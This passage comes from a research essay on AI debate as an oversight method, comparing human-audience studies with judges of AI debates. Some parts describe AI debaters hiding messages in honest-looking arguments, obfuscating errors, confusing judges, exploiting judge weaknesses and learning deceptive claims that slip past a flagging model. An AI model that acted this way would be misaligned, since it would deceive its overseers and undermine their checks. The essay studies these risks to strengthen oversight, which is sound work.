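The proof shows that a debater can send a hidden message through an honest-looking debate, but not that the message would mislead anyone. Holland and colleagues measure what a reader could work out in principle, whether or not the judge notices it, and in their model the message is true. The safe shifts are also at most about 0.04 percentage points per step, so a debater would need a very long debate to reveal much. Debaters who write in ordinary language have far more freedom to choose which facts to mention and in what order. The experiments on conspiracy theories, in which a model persuaded people with accurate but selective facts, are better evidence that such choices can sway people.

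The rule that lets opponents dispute whether true claims support the answer wouldn't help here, because the claims about the bridge do support the answer. Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge a series of estimates that all lean the same way. An opponent that can look back over 100 steps can catch shifts a tenth as large as it could by looking at one step. But the judge has to do more checking, and this rule catches only persistent shifts. A simpler precaution for the bridge is to hold a separate debate about the cause before acting on any belief about it.

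### Which objections depend on human psychology?

Only some of these problems would disappear if the judge were perfectly rational. A judge might, for example, give every piece of evidence exactly the right weight but have only an hour for each debate.

| Objection | Would it still apply to this judge? |
|---|---|
| Simple falsehoods are more appealing than long explanations | No, if the debate narrows to a point she can check in an hour |
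| The liar attacks true steps that sound wrong | Only where her earlier evidence was misleading |
| The liar dodges questions or uses vague wording | Partly. She would count evasion against him, but it would still use up her time |
| Nobody can find the error in an obfuscated argument | Yes |
| True statements give a false impression of something else | Partly. She would allow for selective evidence if she suspected it, but she couldn't know what the debater had left out |

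The argument from public discourse is therefore mostly about psychology, and better or better-trained judges could weaken it. Obfuscated arguments, however, come from a limit on the debaters' computation, so replacing the human judge with an unbiased AI model would not remove them. A new protocol might, but a judge would still have to decide the last question and could get it wrong.

The physics debates had both kinds of problem. People are bad at telling a claim that is 96% likely from one that is nearly certain, which is a psychological limitation. But a perfectly rational judge would also struggle, because if she checked 25 independent claims that were each 96% likely to be true, there would be a 36% chance that she found nothing wrong.

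## How far do findings about audiences apply to judges of AI debates?

Voters, people who read corrections on social media, and judges of AI debates all form opinions from the arguments of other people or systems. Their situations differ in ways that could make true answers more or less likely to win. The last column of the table shows how each difference is likely to affect an AI debater with the true answer, compared with a truthful speaker addressing voters or social media readers.

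| | Voters watching a debate | Onlookers to a correction | Judge of an AI debate | Effect on the truthful AI debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Whom to vote for | Whether a claim is true | Which answer is right | Helps, compared with voters |
| Correct answer | None agreed | Usually | In experiments, but not always in practice | Helps where there is one |
| Reward for accuracy | None | None | Pay or professional duty | Probably helps |
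| Attention | Optional | Brief | Required, within a time limit | Helps |
| Checked evidence | Fact-checks, usually afterwards | Sometimes a link | Sometimes, such as verified quotations | Helps |
| Equality of speakers | Unequal in skill, fame and support | Often unequal, such as an expert and a stranger | Nearly equal if both are copies of one model | Mixed, since neither side gains from charisma or authority |
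| Speakers trained on this audience | Only loosely, through polls and experience | No | Yes, over many debates | Hurts wherever the judge has a weakness |

Most of the differences favour the truthful AI debater. Training debaters on the judge's verdicts could still outweigh these differences, because debaters can learn to exploit the judge's remaining weaknesses. Researchers have tested some of these differences directly, particularly rewards for accuracy and competition between experts.

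### Paying people to be right

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about politics. They may believe different things, but some may be cheering for their party, as when a Democrat says unemployment rose under a Republican president without knowing whether it did. If much of the difference comes from cheering, surveys exaggerate the bias a judge would bring to a question she wanted to get right.

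Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by paying people for correct answers. In their first experiment, one group just answered the questions. Another group answered the same questions, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning an Amazon gift card in a raffle, according to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). Priceonomics reports that in the second experiment, some people could also earn a smaller reward for admitting that they didn't know.

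Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013) quotes results from an early version of the paper. Rewarding correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. Rewarding "don't know" as well reduced it by about 80%. A 20-point gap would shrink to 8 or 9 points with the first kind of reward and to about 4 with both.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found much the same with questions about the economy. In two nationally representative surveys, they offered some people money for correct answers and showed others a message asking them to answer correctly. Both significantly reduced the differences between the parties. The payments were small. Political Wire's *Paying survey respondents could mean better answers* (2016) quotes a New York Times report that a dollar or two made people more accurate and less partisan.

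These experiments suggest that a judge with a reason to be accurate will be less partisan than an ordinary survey respondent. But a smaller gap between the parties' answers doesn't always mean more correct answers, since the gap would also close if everyone admitted they didn't know. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often realise this. Payment can stop people from giving answers they don't believe, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. The paid quiz with Claude showed that it also doesn't protect them from a persuasive liar.

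The results also suggest letting judges say that they can't tell who is right, which an overseer would find more useful than a guess. But if both debaters score zero in training when the judge is undecided, a liar who expects to lose can improve its score by confusing the judge. It may be safer to record the judge's uncertainty for the overseer without using it to reward the debaters.

Partisanship also matters more at some times than at others. Nieman Lab describes research based on news quizzes in which people saw one true story and one fake one and picked the one they thought was true, much as a judge chooses between two debaters. People were 4% more likely to pick the true story if it favoured their party outside an election period, and 11% more likely in the days before the 2020 American presidential election. Studies conducted during campaigns, as many studies of fact-checking were,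 may therefore overstate the bias of a judge working in calmer conditions.

### Two experts, one of them paid to mislead

Courts have long relied on opposing speakers to inform people who know less than the speakers do. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studied this with a laboratory game that resembles AI debate much more closely than a televised debate does. In the game, 324 students answered two-option maths problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test, with 60 seconds for each problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

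Before each problem, the researchers chose two students as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for each of the other students who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered incorrectly. The other expert's pay worked the opposite way. Both were free to lie. The remaining students, whom the researchers called jurors, knew about this arrangement but not which expert gained when they answered correctly.

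In the simplest version, each expert only named an answer. In another version, the experts could give reasons and reply to each other, with up to three turns each, and the jurors then read a transcript. The experts picked their reasons from a list of correct and incorrect ones or wrote their own. When they gave reasons, one expert always defended the right answer and the other the wrong one, so the jurors were in nearly the same position as the judge of an AI debate.

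The researchers also tried fining experts for lying, and checking their statements to replace any lies with the right answer. The table shows how each arrangement changed students' chance of answering correctly, compared with working alone.

| What jurors received | Change in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| The experts' answers | +14 points (may be chance) |
| Answers and reasons | +44 |
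| Answers, with a $1 fine for lying | +51 |
| Answers, with a $15 fine for lying | +56 |
| Answers, with a 50% chance that the researchers replaced any lies | +23 |
| Answers, with all lies replaced | +54 |

Boudreau and McCubbins had expected jurors to learn nothing from the exchange of reasons, because both experts could say whatever they liked and jurors didn't know which one to trust. They allowed an exception for reasons clear enough for jurors to check for themselves, which is probably why reasons helped.

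The 44-point figure probably overstates the benefit. It counts blank answers as incorrect, so experts could raise it just by encouraging jurors to answer. Jurors' earnings are a better measure because they fall with every mistake. Reasons raised earnings by about 13 cents per problem, so the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones rose by about 26 points. That is still a large gain. Quotations from a hidden text can't explain it, because the jurors could see the whole problem.

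The fines worked surprisingly well, considering that a liar could gain up to $5.50 and the smallest fine was $1. But the researchers could impose them only because they already knew the answers. The designer of an AI debate can fine debaters only for claims that someone can check, such as quotations.

Jurors also did well when both experts gave the same answer. They seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth, and that assumption was nearly always correct, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice. It would be much less safe in an AI debate. One of the human experts always earned more when jurors were right, but AI debaters are rewarded only for winning, so both may give the same false answer if most judges believe it.

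### Easy problems and hard ones

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) divided the same problems by difficulty, counting a problem as hard if fewer than half of the students working alone answered it correctly. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, out of a possible 50 cents.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | $0.29 | $0.02 |
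| Heard the experts' answers | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Heard answers and reasons | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| Heard answers, with all lies replaced | $0.45 | $0.38 |

When the experts gave reasons, the truth advantage was about 90 percentage points on easy problems (0.45 divided by 0.50) and 24 points on hard ones. Jurors who read reasons earned 20 cents more on easy problems than those who heard only the answers, but no more on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most jurors couldn't follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the experts just accused each other of lying.

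This comparison is slightly biased against reasons, because experts who only named answers sometimes agreed on the right one, while those who gave reasons never did. Reading the reasons still raised earnings on hard problems by 10 cents compared with working alone. The experts had seen the right answer but may not have understood it, and the jurors had only a minute to decide. Skilled debaters with more time might do better. Even so, the result is a warning for AI debate, which is meant for questions that judges can't answer alone.

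The jurors' ability seemed to matter less than the difficulty of the problem. The researchers split them by SAT maths score, and reading the reasons raised average earnings from 9 to 27 cents in the lower-scoring group and from 16 to 34 cents in the higher-scoring group. Irving and Askell had suspected that debate would make weak judges worse, and the experiment showed no sign of that. But the lower-scoring group included people who had done better than 87% of test-takers nationally, so the experiment provides little evidence about really weak judges.

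### Discernment or doubt

A juror can check a step in a school maths problem, but evaluating a scientific study is harder. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The Court added that cross-examination and opposing evidence would help jurors see the faults in any that got through.

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert has this effect. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented research with either sound or flawed methods. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or an expert who criticised the methods. An opposing expert made jurors doubt both experts, whether or not the testimony addressed the methods. Jurors also gave more guilty verdicts when there was an opposing expert. If the criticism had worked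 as the court hoped, they would have trusted the flawed research less and the sound research about as much as before.

*Expert Evidence*, a summary of this research, notes that opposing experts do identify flaws when they testify against an expert whose research is poor. But they failed to help jurors tell poor research from good.

Suppose jurors trust 70% of sound studies and 60% of flawed ones. An opponent who helps them see flaws might leave their trust in sound studies at 70% and reduce their trust in flawed ones to 30%. An opponent who only makes them suspicious might reduce their trust to 50% for sound studies and 40% for flawed ones. They would then accept fewer flawed studies, but sound studies would be no more likely to beat flawed ones than before, so training on their verdicts would not favour the truth any more strongly.

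A juror who distrusts both experts can still rely on the rest of the evidence, but a judge of an AI debate who distrusts both debaters may have only her prior belief to rely on. In Levett and Kovera's experiment, distrust of both experts probably favoured the prosecution, because jurors discounted the testimony that had helped the defence.

*Making Science Clear in Court*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes later work in which opposing experts helped jurors to distinguish good research from bad when they used a visual demonstration to go through the flaws and explain why these invalidated the conclusions. Cross-examination by a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors to notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable or that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to.

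Legal professionals did no better than jurors. The quality of a study made no difference to whether judges would admit it as evidence, and 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude testimony about it whether the research was good or bad. But graduate students in psychology were much better than law students at evaluating research methods and statistics. Someone choosing judges for AI debates should therefore look for knowledge of the subject and not rely on general experience of weighing arguments.

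The results of the maths game and the mock trials seem to conflict on whether opposing experts help, but the same explanation fits both. Opposition helped when it gave jurors something they could check or understand for themselves. Otherwise, it did little or made them doubt everyone. This pattern supports the original idea of narrowing a debate to a point the judge can decide, and suggests that debate will help little if the judge can't decide even that point.

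### The judge's time

Many people who would accept useful information for free won't pay for it. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez in which 97% of people chose to receive information from others when it was free. A small charge reduced this to 50%, and a larger one to 4%. Watching a political debate takes voters an evening, and one vote is very unlikely to change the result, so they have little reason to listen carefully. An AI debate's designers can pay the judge for her time, but they can't guarantee that she will understand what she reads, and training requires so many verdicts that the time for each one is limited.

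### Which findings carry over

Findings about what people believe carry over better than findings about whom they support. Onlookers in the study of 47 news stories judged how accurate each story was, and true and false corrections influenced them about equally. A judge who can't check the debaters' claims has much the same task and could make the same mistakes. The effect of other viewers' reactions probably carries over too, at least when a judge is unsure. So does the risk that a judge who weighs a debate correctly will still reach a wrong verdict because of a strong false belief.

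The finding that televised debates don't change votes does not apply to judges of AI debates, because a voter can notice that a candidate is wrong and vote for him anyway. The loyalty of Trump's supporters does not apply either, because a judge has no history with an anonymous debater. The finding that the effects of corrections fade matters only if a judge needs to use what she learned in one debate in a later one.

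Other findings apply only to some questions. Partisan bias should matter in debates about gun control or vaccines, but much less in a debate about a mathematical proof. Drawing attention to a favourable topic, which seems to have helped Le Pen, should help a debater only when the judge has to weigh several considerations. Research on a speaker's likeability and style is most relevant when the judge has to decide who argued better.

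*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI safety research commonly involves "fuzzy tasks", where it isn't clear what a correct answer would look like and people's approval of an answer doesn't show that it is correct. The paper warns that debate may not work on these tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. For example, five safety tests may all suggest that an AI system is honest, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. Even if two debaters agreed on every result, the judge could still have no reliable way to decide how much the five results prove together. The discouraging research on voters becomes more relevant the more a verdict depends on this kind of overall judgement.

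All these comparisons assume a human judge. An AI judge doesn't get bored or support a political party in the way a voter does, but it may have learned human preferences from its training data. It can also have weaknesses of its own, such as favouring whichever argument comes first. Research on human audiences can suggest biases to test for in AI judges, but it can't show which ones they have.

### Studying the judges themselves

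Voudouris and colleagues argue that making AI systems behave as people want is largely a human problem. Developers rely on people's judgements to select training data, teach models which answers people prefer, audit finished systems and supervise them at work, yet researchers know little about how reliable those judgements are. The paper identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** People's verdicts depend partly on how and when someone asks them.
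- **Plural and contested values.** People disagree about what a good answer is.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** AI systems produce far more work than people can read.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** People find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise.
- **Expertise-limited verification.** People can't check work that requires knowledge they lack.

Debate mainly addresses the judge's limited attention and expertise, by directing her to a small point that she can check. It does not settle disagreements about values, and it could reduce or increase her bias. Research on audiences is informative about bias but much less so about expertise, because participants typically rate news headlines or politicians rather than expert work.

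Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, give examples of human biases that could distort training. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, an initial number can pull their estimates towards it, and they often stop searching once they find an answer that seems good enough. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, but researchers have rarely examined them in people evaluating long AI-written texts. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* includes the question of how to design evaluations that limit the damage from such errors.

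*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes an attempt to model how people judge debates. The researchers give an advantage, such as a particular type of argument, first to one side of a debate and then to the other. If the winner changes, the advantage influenced the verdict. They also collect the whole debate, the evidence the debaters used and the judge's reasons. They planned to release a first version of their data and model by September 2026.

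*Can we trust the judge?* proposes using a model of human psychology during the debate. The judge would rate the truth of each smaller claim, state her confidence and choose a winner. Meanwhile, a model trained on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments, would flag claims with a high risk of deceiving her. The system could block these claims or send them for further checks. However, debaters trained under this system would learn to write deceptive claims that the model doesn't flag.

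The same difficulty arises when a model of human judges replaces them during training. The model can predict people's verdicts well on ordinary debates and still fail on arguments unlike any in its data, and training would push debaters towards those arguments. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's predictions with people's verdicts on debates from before and after training.
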